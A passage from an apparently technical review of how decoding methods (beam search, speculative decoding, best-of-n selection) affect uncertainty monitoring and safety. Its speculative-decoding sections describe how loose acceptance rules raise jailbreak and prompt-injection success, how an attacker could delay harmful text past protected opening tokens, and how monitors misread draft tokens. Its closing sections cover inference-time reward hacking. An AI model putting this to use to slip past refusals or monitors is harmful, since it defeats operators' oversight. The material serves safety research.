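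Some of the drop may come from the software or from overly long answers. Since beam search looks for probable text, its answers should have lower negative log-probabilities than greedy ones. On summaries, the average fell from 20.70 to 17.81 for Zephyr-7B-β but rose from 9.00 to 351.83 for Llama3-8B-RLHF. Either the Llama summaries were far too long or the program scored them differently. Beam search also cut Llama3-8B-RLHF's success rate on the programming problems from 39.6% to 18.9%. The PRR for beam search is therefore measured on a different and sometimes worse set of answers, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that change from a change in how well the score works.

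Preference training affected which decoding rule did best. Hashimoto and colleagues compared a version of Llama 3 8B trained only on example answers with versions that had also gone through preference training. Beam search gave the better PRR more often before preference training by reinforcement learning than after it. They suggest that this training makes models overconfident, so beam search finds poor answers with low uncertainty scores. Preference training tended to lower the PRR on trivia questions and raise it on translation. Direct preference optimisation, a different training method, improved the PRR in fewer cases, perhaps because it concentrates more probability on the top token.

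On trivia questions, switching from greedy decoding to beam search lowered average token entropy from 0.80 to 0.52 for Llama3-8B-RLHF and from 0.44 to 0.30 for Zephyr-7B-β. An alarm that kept a threshold set on greedy answers would therefore go off less often after the switch, whether or not the answers had improved.

### Using the beam as a list of alternatives

Fadeeva and colleagues take an answer the model has given, usually by greedy decoding, and measure how much the model's other possible answers differ from it. Let d(y) be the difference in meaning between the given answer and another answer y, from 0 for the same meaning to 1 for a different one. The uncertainty score U is the average of d(y) over all the answers the model might give, weighted by probability. The usual way to estimate U is to sample M answers from the model and average their d(y).

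Short answers often repeat in such a sample. When Gemma 3 4B answered trivia questions in two to four tokens, 30–50% of its ten samples duplicated an earlier one. The repeats do carry information, because they show that an answer is common, but the model's own probabilities give the same information without the noise. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore run a beam search of width M, which returns M distinct answers b₁ to b_M, and weight each by its share of their total probability:

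w_i = p(b_i) / Σ_j p(b_j)

U_beam = Σ_i w_i · d(b_i)

The weights matter because a beam lists each answer once, however common it is. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, had already weighted beam answers by probability for translation and speech recognition.

In the birthplace example, greedy decoding returns New York. The other answers have a combined probability of 0.80, so U is 0.80 if they all count as different from New York. A beam of width five finds every answer except San Diego and gives a weighted estimate of 0.79. An estimate from five random samples would typically be off by about 0.18.

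### When the beam is more accurate than sampling

The beam estimate ignores every answer outside the beam, which can bias it. Random samples have no such bias, but their average varies from one draw to the next. Fadeeva and colleagues work out when the bias is smaller than the noise. Let m be the total probability of the answers in the beam, and let μ_in and μ_out be the average differences inside and outside it. The true score is then

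U = m · μ_in + (1 − m) · μ_out

The beam estimate equals μ_in, so its error is

μ_in − U = (1 − m)(μ_in − μ_out)

The mean of M random samples has an expected squared error of σ²/M, where σ² is the variance of d(y). Comparing the two squared errors shows that the beam is more accurate when

(1 − m) · |μ_in − μ_out| < σ / √M

Nobody can compute μ_out directly, because there are far too many possible answers. The paper therefore gives a threshold that depends only on the beam's total probability:

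m > 1 − 1 / (2√M)

For ten answers the threshold is 0.842, and 22.7% of 2,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA met it with Gemma 3 4B.

This threshold doesn't guarantee that the beam is more accurate. Its derivation sets both |μ_in − μ_out| and σ to their largest possible values, 1 and ½, which is safe for |μ_in − μ_out| but makes the condition too easy to meet in the case of σ. Suppose the beam holds 85% of the probability, every answer in it means the same as the given answer, and every answer outside it means something else. The true score is 0.15 and the beam estimate is 0, so the squared error is 0.0225. Ten random samples have an expected squared error of only 0.15 × 0.85 / 10 = 0.01275.

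A valid threshold needs a lower bound on the variance. The gap between the two groups of answers alone contributes m(1 − m)(μ_in − μ_out)², so σ² is at least that large. Putting this into the condition and cancelling gives

m > M / (M + 1)

or 0.909 for ten answers. Every question that meets this stricter threshold also meets the paper's, so the guarantee covers at most 22.7% of the questions. The beam can still be more accurate below the threshold if the answers it leaves out differ from the given answer about as much as those it includes. Whether that happens often enough is a matter for experiment.

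### Results on short answers

Fadeeva and colleagues tested six open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on six question-answering datasets. Two datasets required answers from memory, two supplied a passage and two were multiple-choice. Each method used ten alternatives to the greedy answer. The table gives the mean PRR across the datasets for the average difference in meaning and for CoCoA, which multiplies that difference by the answer's negative log-probability.

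| Model | Difference, samples | Difference, beam | CoCoA, samples | CoCoA, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 50.5 | 54.3 | 50.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 37.9 | 41.7 | 40.4 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B base | 63.0 | 65.0 | 58.7 | 61.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B instruct | 20.6 | 25.2 | 31.4 | 34.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B base | 47.7 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B instruct | 32.7 | 35.5 | 33.4 | 34.7 |

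For all five scores the paper tested, the average with beam search was at least as high as with samples on every model. Many of the gains are no larger than the reported margins of error, which are mostly 2 to 6 points, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single gain. The 30 comparisons are not independent, though, because the scores use the same questions and the same alternatives.

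Some large losses don't show in the averages. For the instruction-trained Gemma 3 4B, switching from samples to the beam lowered the PRR for the average difference from 54.9 to 41.3 on TriviaQA and from 41.5 to 32.1 on WebQuestions, the two datasets that test memory. The model's average PRR rose only because of gains on other datasets, such as HotpotQA, where the PRR rose from 6.8 to 27.3. An operator would therefore need to test the method on the model and the kind of question it will be used for.

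Adjusting the temperature did not make sampling match beam search. Fadeeva and colleagues used two base models and 500 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. They drew samples at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.7 and reweighted them to correct for the temperature. For the average difference, beam search did better than sampling at every temperature in all four combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA, the PRR for beam search levelled off at about five alternatives.

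### Why both findings can be right

Fadeeva and colleagues also ran their experiment with the system returning the top answer from the beam instead of the greedy one. This arrangement, which Hashimoto and colleagues also tested, produced a similar loss. The table compares the PRR of sequence probability for greedy and top beam answers, and gives the PRR of the average difference when the system returns the top beam answer.

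| Model | Sequence probability, greedy answer | Sequence probability, top beam answer | Difference from samples, top beam answer | Difference from beam, top beam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 41.0 | 39.9 | 43.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 34.4 | 17.4 | 22.9 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B base | 47.1 | 40.0 | 42.4 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B instruct | 29.2 | 21.3 | 33.3 | 39.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B base | 37.6 | 39.0 | 44.6 | 44.0 |
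| Qwen 3 8B instruct | 28.9 | 9.0 | 27.2 | 34.6 |

When the system returned the top beam answer, sequence probability became less useful in five of the six models. In all six, the average difference between that answer and the other beam answers then did better than sequence probability. These answers were all short, so the long outputs in Hashimoto and colleagues' tasks can't fully explain their result.

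A likely reason is that beam search selects answers for high probability, which is also what the score measures. When the model is nearly certain, greedy decoding and beam search return the same answer with the same score. When the probability is spread over many answers, beam search often finds a more probable answer than greedy decoding does. In the birthplace example, this lowers the negative log-probability from 1.61 for New York to 1.02 for San Francisco. Beam search therefore lowers scores mainly on questions where the model is unsure, bringing them closer to the scores on questions where it is sure. Comparing the answer with the alternatives still shows that the model is unsure, since answers other than San Francisco have a combined probability of 0.64.

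Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that the probability of a model's most likely answer, p(y*), is a principled measure of uncertainty. If any answer other than y* counts as an error, a randomly sampled answer is an error with probability 1 − p(y*). They approximated y* by the greedy answer. Across six models and three datasets, the greedy answer's negative log-probability had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best of five methods that used ten samples. In their simulations with a tiny vocabulary, greedy decoding and beam search both usually gave accurate estimates of p(y*). A monitor could therefore use beam search to estimate p(y*) while users still receive greedy answers.

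The list of answers from a single beam search is more useful for estimating confidence than the top answers from repeated searches. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) generated five responses to each TriviaQA question under several decoding rules and computed the semantic entropy of each set. The entropy predicted errors much better with random sampling than with greedy decoding or beam search. This is expected, because a deterministic rule returns the same answer on every run, apart from rounding effects, so the entropy is zero. When Fadeeva and colleagues instead computed semantic entropy from the ten weighted answers in a single beam, the average PRR for Gemma 3 4B was 47.2, compared with 40.1 for random samples.

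### Longer answers

Beam search's advantage over sampling shrinks as answers get longer. Fadeeva and colleagues split the questions from TriviaQA and CoQA into five groups by the length of Gemma 3 4B's greedy answer. Beam search clearly beat sampling for the shortest answers, but the gap became negligible at about seven tokens. At eight tokens or more, only about 17% of random samples were duplicates, so beam search had less repetition to remove.

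The beam also covers less of the total probability. Ten answers together can have at most ten times the probability of the most likely one. If the most likely answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its probability is about 0.003%, and a beam of ten covers less than 0.03%. The estimate then gives almost no information about the remaining answers.

The ten answers in the beam may differ only in wording. For one trivia question, the beam included "sixth", "6", "6th" and "six", which mean much the same thing. For a long answer, versions with slightly different wording could fill the whole beam, making the model look more certain than it is.

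Having many good answers, like length, can spread probability out. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, compared translation, where one sentence has many good versions, with grammar correction, where there are fewer. The translation models spread their probability too widely, and very wide beams lowered the quality of their output. Grammar correction did not have this problem.

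Fadeeva and colleagues limited answers to at most 20 tokens in every dataset and leave longer text as an open question. Their results therefore support using the beam to check a name, a date or a multiple-choice answer, but not a paragraph or a chain of reasoning. A monitor could use the beam to check short factual claims within a longer reply, but it would first have to turn each claim into a question.

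According to the paper, the scores take almost no extra computation when a system already decodes with beam search. Few chat systems do, because the method works poorly for open-ended text and, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives similar outputs however uncertain the prompt is. Most operators would have to run the search separately for the monitor, which requires the model's token probabilities. The monitor would then give the same score each time it checked the same answer, apart from rounding effects, whereas a score from random samples can be above the alarm threshold on one run and below it on the next.

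## Speculative decoding and whether outputs stay the same

Operators use speculative decoding to get the same answers faster. If it works as intended, the results of a safety test run without it also apply to a deployment that uses it. Providers without it would struggle to compete on speed or price. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that, when the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens, throughput rises by 66% for Llama 3 70B and doubles for Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token.

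Speculative decoding saves time because much of each run of a large model is spent reading the model's weights from memory. The model normally runs once for every token, but checking several proposed tokens in one run takes little longer than producing a single token.

### The acceptance rule

The standard method comes from Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. Let p be the target model's distribution over the next token and q the draft model's. Each round works as follows:

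1. The draft model writes a few tokens, often five, sampling each one from q.
2. The target model runs once over all of them, which gives p at every position.
3. Working from left to right, the program accepts each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it. It then draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to sum to one.
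5. If it accepts every drafted token, it draws one more from p.

A round with five drafted tokens therefore adds between one and six tokens to the answer.

Suppose the target model has a 0.7 probability of opening with a refusal and a 0.3 probability of opening with compliance, while the draft model's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.

| Opening | Drafted | Accepted if drafted | Drafted and accepted | Redrawn | Total |
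|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.2 | 100% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Comply | 0.8 | 37.5% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The program rejects a drafted opening half the time. Since p − q is positive only for the refusal, every replacement is a refusal, which brings the total probability of a refusal back to 0.7.

The same thing happens for any p and q. A token x can enter the answer in two ways. The draft model may propose it and the program accept it, which has probability

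q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

Otherwise, the program may reject the draft and pick x as the replacement. The overall chance of acceptance is β = Σ_u min(p(u), q(u)), so a rejection has probability 1 − β. The positive part of p(x) − q(x) equals p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), and these values sum to 1 − β over the vocabulary. Rescaling divides by 1 − β and the chance of rejection multiplies by it, so the second route contributes p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). Adding the two routes gives

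min(p(x), q(x)) + p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)) = p(x)

*A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends this by induction from one token to whole sequences.

The proof holds for any draft model. A poor draft model causes more rejections and slows the system down, but the answers keep the same probabilities. The proof also holds with temperature and truncation, as long as p and q are the distributions after those adjustments. Under greedy decoding, p puts all its probability on the target model's top token, so the program accepts a drafted token only if it matches that token.

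### Looser rules

Several methods give up the guarantee in order to accept more drafted tokens, which saves more time. Leviathan and colleagues describe one that uses a lenience parameter l between 0 and 1 and accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/(l · q(x))). No token's probability can then exceed 1/l times its probability under the target model. With l = 0.5, the program in the example accepts 75% of the drafted compliant openings instead of 37.5%. Compliance rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the most the bound allows, and refusal falls to 0.4.

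At temperature zero, a loose acceptance rule can reverse the outcome. One greedy version accepts a drafted token if its probability under the target model is at least l times that of the top token. With l = 0.4, the threshold in the example is 0.28. The draft model's first choice, compliance, has a probability of 0.3 under the target model, so it passes. This system would therefore always open with compliance, whereas ordinary greedy decoding would always open with a refusal.

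Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, measured how six loose rules affected safety. They paired Qwen3-8B with a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model and Llama-3.1-8B with a one-billion-parameter one, and decoded greedily. They tested each system on 200 jailbreak prompts, 200 prompt injections (instructions hidden in other text to hijack the model), 164 programming problems and 200 mathematics problems. The table shows what share of the target model's advantage over the draft model each system kept, so 1 matches the target and 0 matches the draft.

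| Test | Qwen, exact rule | Qwen, loose rules | Llama, exact rule | Llama, loose rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Prompt injection | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Programming | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The loose rules raised the jailbreak success rate from 10.5% to about 26% for Qwen and from 8.5% to about 34% for Llama. An operator who checked a loose rule only on mathematics would miss most of this increase. The averages cover settings from cautious to aggressive, so they depend on the range that Zhang and colleagues chose. The rules also differ a great deal. With Qwen, the MARS rule kept 0.99 of the advantage on jailbreaks, while SpecCascade kept 0.57.

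The exact rule should score 1 in every row, apart from rounding. Its score of 0.91 for Llama means that about seven percentage points more jailbreaks succeeded than with the target model alone. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the gap. Rounding and inconsistent labels from the judge model, GPT-4o-mini, could both contribute.

Zhang and colleagues found that loose rules depart furthest from the target model in the first few tokens. This harms safety more than mathematics because those tokens largely decide whether the model refuses, as Kaya's forced openings also showed, while a mathematical solution depends on every step. SecureSD, the remedy from Zhang's group, applies the exact rule to the opening tokens and the loose rule afterwards. Protecting one token improved Qwen's jailbreak score by 0.27. Llama's score improved by only 0.04 with one token protected but by 0.32 with four, which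 brought it back to the target model's level with almost no loss of speed.

An attacker who knows about SecureSD could try to delay the harmful part of a reply until the loose rule takes over. Zhang and colleagues tested this with prompt injections that made the model repeat the original question first. With the first 12 tokens protected, Qwen resisted 60.5% of these attacks, compared with 41.5% under the loose rules and 62.5% for the target model alone. They suggest that a protected opening keeps the rest of the reply close to what the target model would write, so the program rejects more of the draft model's later tokens.

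### Three kinds of sameness

"The output does not change" can mean three things, and evidence for one isn't always evidence for another.

- **Identical bytes**: both systems return exactly the same text for the same prompt.
- **Identical distribution**: every possible answer has the same probability in both systems, although two particular draws may differ.
- **Equivalent behaviour**: a rate of interest, such as the refusal rate, differs by less than a stated margin.

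The proof shows that speculative decoding has the same output distribution as ordinary decoding, assuming exact arithmetic. When the temperature is above zero, the two can still produce different text from the same random seed, because speculative decoding uses some of its random numbers to accept or reject tokens. At temperature zero, each prompt has only one possible output, so identical distributions imply identical text.

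Equivalent behaviour is a weaker claim than byte-identical output. Two systems can refuse equally often but on different prompts, and a margin of three percentage points allows 30 extra harmful replies per thousand requests. However, a change in wording that breaks byte identity may not affect safety.

### Why greedy text changes with the server's load

Some of the refusal flips at temperature zero are caused by rounding, which depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with three digits of precision, where 1230 + 23.4 is rounded to 1250. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

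Thinking Machines Lab showed that the same prompt can produce different outputs at temperature zero mainly because the number of requests in a batch varies. The software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition. In 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero, the lab got 80 different completions. After it switched to operations that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. Many people instead blame the parallel cores of graphics chips, which can finish their work in any order. But the standard operations that produce a token don't depend on which core finishes first, and repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives the same bits every time.

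The near-ties that let rounding change a token are rare. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two outputs for each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, after which they diverged almost at once.

This suggests that rounding will seldom change whether an ordinary reply opens with a refusal, unless the prompt is already near the boundary between refusal and compliance, as some of Larsen's were. Rounding has many more chances to change the output when a model reasons at length before replying. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran greedy decoding with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the 16-bit number format bf16, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy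 on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9%. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

Rounding also shifts token probabilities even when the text stays the same. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies these shifts and notes that they can affect sampling above temperature zero. A monitor that uses log-probabilities may therefore give slightly different scores to identical replies.

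Serving programs can prevent the variation, but doing so slows them down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving program SGLang adopted Thinking Machines Lab's approach. When Gond and colleagues sent SGLang 11 requests, one of which needed a reproducible answer, total throughput fell by 56% because the whole batch had to use the slower operations. Their own system borrows the structure of speculative decoding. It generates text in the normal, fast way, recomputes 32 to 64 tokens at a time with a fixed order of additions, and returns to the last matching token if the two versions differ. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

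Most deployments have no such protection. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes greedy answers that depend on whether a prompt runs alone or in a batch. Speculative decoding adds another source of variation because the target model processes several positions per run instead of one, which can change the order of additions even when the server has no other requests.

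### A test at temperature zero

Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested whether a draft model's safety behaviour can carry over into the final answer. The core experiment used 953 prompts and three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models, with targets of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. About half the prompts tested safety, through harmful requests, jailbreaks, social bias and common falsehoods. The rest were knowledge and science questions. Kadadekar ran each target model in vLLM with and without speculative decoding, labelled the answers with fixed text-matching rules, and compared them. The core experiment has 16,783 samples, and further experiments added 44,066 matched samples.

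With the exact rule, 2,592 of 2,859 answers (90.66%) were identical byte for byte. Kadadekar attributes the differences in the other 267 to rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. The classifier's label changed between safe and unsafe for 10 of those 267, which is 0.35% of all the answers, or about 0.7% of the 1,404 answers to safety prompts. Refusal rates on harmful requests were the same with and without speculative decoding in all three pairs, at 79%, 97% and 98%.

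Kadadekar then trained a one-billion-parameter Llama draft model to favour harmful answers by reversing the labels in a set of human preferences. On its own, this model refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the normal draft. When it drafted for an unmodified three-billion-parameter target, all 4,006 outputs were byte-identical to those produced with the normal draft. This result follows from the proof, so the experiment is mainly a check that vLLM implements the greedy rule correctly. The result also suggests that the differences from ordinary decoding come from checking tokens in blocks, not from what the draft model proposes.

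Changing the number format altered the text much more than using a draft model did. When Kadadekar switched from fp16 to bf16, another 16-bit format, only 36–53% of outputs stayed the same, according to the detailed results, though the abstract gives this range as the share that changed. The refusal rate for harmful requests changed by at most one point.

The paper also tests for equivalent behaviour by checking whether the data rule out a difference of three percentage points or more in either direction. Kadadekar reports a pass in 25 of 27 core comparisons. In the other two, both systems scored 100%, which made the standard error zero and the test unusable. These passes deserve less weight than the comparison of texts because, for a single pair of models, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 7.4 to 8.3 points, more than twice the margin. In the experiment on number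 formats, the paper counts a change from 40.8% to 43.5% on jailbreaks as a pass. That comparison should have failed, because with only 120 jailbreak prompts the uncertainty around the 2.7-point difference extends beyond three points.

The sample count also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Of the additional matched samples, more than half (24,036) repeat the core experiment with new random seeds, which greedy decoding doesn't use. The rest reuse the same 953 prompts with a different draft model, number format or draft length.

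Another criterion limits the effect size, measured by Cohen's h, which compares two rates after a transformation that gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. Kadadekar set the cutoff at 0.1 after seeing that the largest value for refusals was 0.024, and acknowledges that this is circular. That value is also below the conventional cutoff of 0.2. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, refused 83.9% of harmful requests with speculative decoding, but Kadadekar didn't test it without speculative decoding, so there is no matched comparison at that size.

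Kadadekar also tested a looser rule, typical acceptance, and found no significant change in safety. The choice of rules may explain why this result seems to conflict with that of Zhang and colleagues, who also decoded greedily. Kadadekar says the study's two rules come close to requiring an exact match at temperature zero, whereas several that Zhang and colleagues tested can accept a token other than the target model's first choice. MARS, for instance, accepts the second choice if its logit is close enough to the top one. An operator therefore needs to know which tokens a rule can accept at the temperature in use.

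### Above temperature zero, and with branching drafts

A greedy test leaves much of the exact rule unchecked, because greedy decoding needs neither the ratio p/q nor the rescaled replacement distribution. Suppose a bug makes the draft model sample at T = 1 while the program computes q at T = 2. In the earlier example, the program would use draft probabilities of 0.33 and 0.67 instead of 0.2 and 0.8. It would accept 45% of drafted compliant openings instead of 37.5%, and the probability of a refusal would fall from 0.70 to 0.64. The same bug would have no effect at temperature zero, so a greedy test would not detect it.

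No published study appears to compare the safety of the exact rule with that of ordinary sampling above temperature zero. The nearest evidence is from Zhang and colleagues, who tested SecureSD with Qwen at four temperatures from 0 to 1. SecureSD improved the jailbreak score of the loose rules by 0.24 to 0.27 at every temperature. This shows that SecureSD works under sampling, but not that the exact rule preserves the target model's refusal rate in real software.

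Such a comparison would need many samples, because sampled texts differ even when the systems behave identically, so comparing them byte by byte is uninformative. If the true refusal rate is about 90%, detecting a one-point change with 80% probability takes roughly 14,000 independent replies from each system. Comparing the probabilities of individual opening tokens would take far less computation and could reveal an error like the one in the example.

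Some newer systems, such as EAGLE and Medusa, can draft a tree of alternative continuations instead of just one. Kadadekar didn't test them, and there appears to be no matched safety comparison of them. The proof for a single draft doesn't automatically cover a program that chooses among several branches, which needs its own acceptance rule and a proof for that rule.

### What a monitor may see differently

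If the exact rule works, a monitor that reads only the finished reply gets the same input as before. A monitor connected to the serving program may also receive text that users never see.

**Draft tokens.** In the refusal example, the draft model proposes a compliant opening 80% of the time, although only 30% of replies begin with one. A monitor that read the drafts would raise many alarms about answers that nobody receives. Reading only the accepted drafts would still overstate the rate of compliance. *DIVERSED* (2026) proves that accepted tokens follow the smaller of p and q at each token, rescaled to sum to one, so 60% of the accepted openings in the example are compliant, compared with 30% of replies. To get the right rate, the monitor also needs the replacements, which are all refusals here.

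Disagreement between the draft and target models may itself be a useful signal. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) uses a small draft model trained to recover from harmful openings, and measures how often its tokens are accepted. The acceptance rate differed clearly between harmful requests and mathematics problems, especially at the start of a reply. When the rate is low, the system gives the small model more influence over the answer. This deliberately changes the output distribution, so the exact rule's guarantee doesn't apply. It is also unclear how much of the difference in acceptance rates comes from harm, because text about mathematics may be easier for a small model to predict. There is little reason to expect the same signal from a draft model without special safety training.

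**Activations for rejected tokens.** The target model computes activations for every drafted token before the program decides which to keep. If the program accepts each token with probability 0.8 and the draft has five tokens, the formula of Leviathan and colleagues gives an average of 3.69 new tokens per round. One of these comes from the target model itself, so the program keeps about 2.7 of the drafted tokens and discards 2.3. A probe that scored every drafted token would take nearly half its readings from text that never reaches the user. If it raised an alarm based on the highest score in a reply, a rejected harmful draft could trigger it even when the final answer was a refusal.

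A system can also read the drafts deliberately. *SafeSpec* (2026) attaches a small safety classifier to the target model and judges the proposed text in the same run that checks it, so the system can detect a risk before releasing the text. No published study seems to have measured how an ordinary probe, trained on normal decoding, performs when its input includes rejected tokens.

With a five-token draft, monitors that check a reply after every token may receive up to six tokens at once. If the program sends each block to the user immediately, the monitor can't stop the reply partway through a block. Holding each block until the check is complete avoids this but adds a short delay. Gond and colleagues' system already holds back unverified text. There appears to be no published test of how block size affects a monitor that reads a reply as it is written.

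The timing of the blocks can also reveal information to outsiders. Easy passages arrive in longer blocks because the program accepts more of the draft. Kadadekar describes work by Wei and colleagues in which an observer used these patterns to identify users' inputs and to extract stored text at more than 25 tokens per second. An operator can therefore leak private data through the speed of the replies even if the output distribution stays exactly the same.

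## Choosing the best of several samples

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the model and returns the one with the highest score. This deliberately changes the model's output distribution, unlike exact speculative decoding. The scorer is usually a reward model trained on human comparisons of answers to predict which ones people prefer.

### The distribution of the winner

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out how often best-of-n returns each answer. Let F(y) be the probability that one ordinary sample scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all n samples do, which has probability F(y)^n. Subtracting the chance that all n score strictly lower gives the probability that y wins:

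P_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

This assumes that no two different answers have the same score. Suppose a model gives a poor answer half the time, a fair one 30% of the time and a good one 20% of the time, and the scorer ranks them correctly. With n = 2, the selected answer is good with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, fair with probability 0.8² − 0.5² = 0.39, and poor with probability 0.5² = 0.25.

The usual measure of how far selection moves the output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P_n(y)/P(y)) over the answers that best-of-n returns. If single answers are all very improbable, an answer's rank u among ordinary answers is spread evenly from 0 (worst score) to 1 (best). The best of n has a rank below u with probability u^n, so its density is n·u^(n−1). The log ratio is then log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u over winners is −1/n, which gives

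KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the expression gives 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, though researchers had often treated it as exact. With two equally likely answers, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as n increases.

A rare failure can become much more common even when the divergence is small. Best-of-n can make an answer, or a class of answers, up to n times as likely. If a harmful kind of answer has a probability of one in 10,000 and the scorer always ranks it highest, best-of-16 returns it about 16 times in 10,000. This adds only about 0.003 nats to the divergence, because the divergence is an average over all answers and nearly all of them are harmless.

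### A hidden flaw in one answer in twenty

Suppose 5% of a model's answers have a flaw that users can't see, such as a security hole in a program. The table gives the percentage of returned answers with the flaw, depending on how the score relates to the flaw.

| Scorer | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers flawed answers | 5 | 19 | 56 | 96 |
| Ranks all flawed answers somewhere in the top half | 5 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
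| Ignores the flaw | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always ranks flawed answers last | 5 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The first row is the chance that at least one of the n samples has the flaw, since one flawed sample is enough for a flawed answer to win. The second row assumes that the flaws are spread evenly over the top half, where they make up 10% of answers. For large n, the winner nearly always comes from that half, so its chance of being flawed approaches 10%. In the last row, a flawed answer wins only if all n samples are flawed.

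All four rows follow from one formula. If Q(u) is the share of flawed answers at rank u, the chance that the winner is flawed is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

As n grows, the weight n·u^(n−1) concentrates near u = 1. With 16 samples, half of all selected answers come from the top 4.2% of answers, and with 64, half come from the top 1.1%. Selection can therefore raise or lower risk, depending mostly on which few answers the scorer scores highest.

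### Harmful answers under two reward models

A reward model that rewards helpfulness may score a harmful answer above a refusal, because the harmful one does what the user asked. Operators therefore often apply a safety filter before the selection step. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) tested whether such a filter is enough in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They drew 256 answers at T = 1 from Qwen2.5-7B for each of 714 harmful or jailbreak prompts. The classifier Llama Guard 3 removed answers it judged unsafe, a reward model chose one of the rest, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark judged whether the chosen answer was harmful.

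When the Beaver reward model chose among the answers that passed the filter, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%. The difference came entirely from the ranking, because the answers, the filter's decisions and the safety labels were the same in both runs. At 256 samples, only 1.6% of prompts had no safe answer that passed the filter, whichever reward model was used. In the other cases where an unsafe answer was chosen, it had outscored a safe one that also passed. All these percentages exclude prompts for which no answer passed the filter.

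This outcome can't be predicted from the filter's average accuracy, which was identical in both runs. Wachi and colleagues also show that a very accurate filter can fail if the few unsafe answers it passes score highly. If 1% of all answers are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, best-of-100 returns one of them at least 63% of the time.

The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, and selection could favour answers that it wrongly labels unsafe. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the finding that two reward models moved the same measure in opposite directions.

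### When more samples make answers worse

Selecting by an imperfect score leads to the winner's curse, named for auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth. The more answers the program draws, the more likely the winner's score overstates its quality. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish the proxy reward, which the program maximises, from the true reward, which the operator cares about. As selection gets stronger, the true reward can start to fall while the proxy reward and the divergence from the base model keep rising. They call this inference-time reward hacking, and they call the point where the fall begins the hacking threshold. In best-of-n, the strength of selection is n, the number of answers drawn.

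Their main theorem, as printed, states that for any bounded true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. This is too broad. If only answers ranked between 0.9 and 0.99 or above 0.9999 are good, the chance that the selected answer is good is 9% at n = 1, 71% at n = 25, 6% at n = 500 and 99% at n = 50,000, so it turns twice. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a version that allows for such cases, in which the curve of average true reward over n can't have more turns than the curve of true quality over rank. It is still reasonable to expect a single peak when the scorer is informative over most of its range and misleading only at the top.

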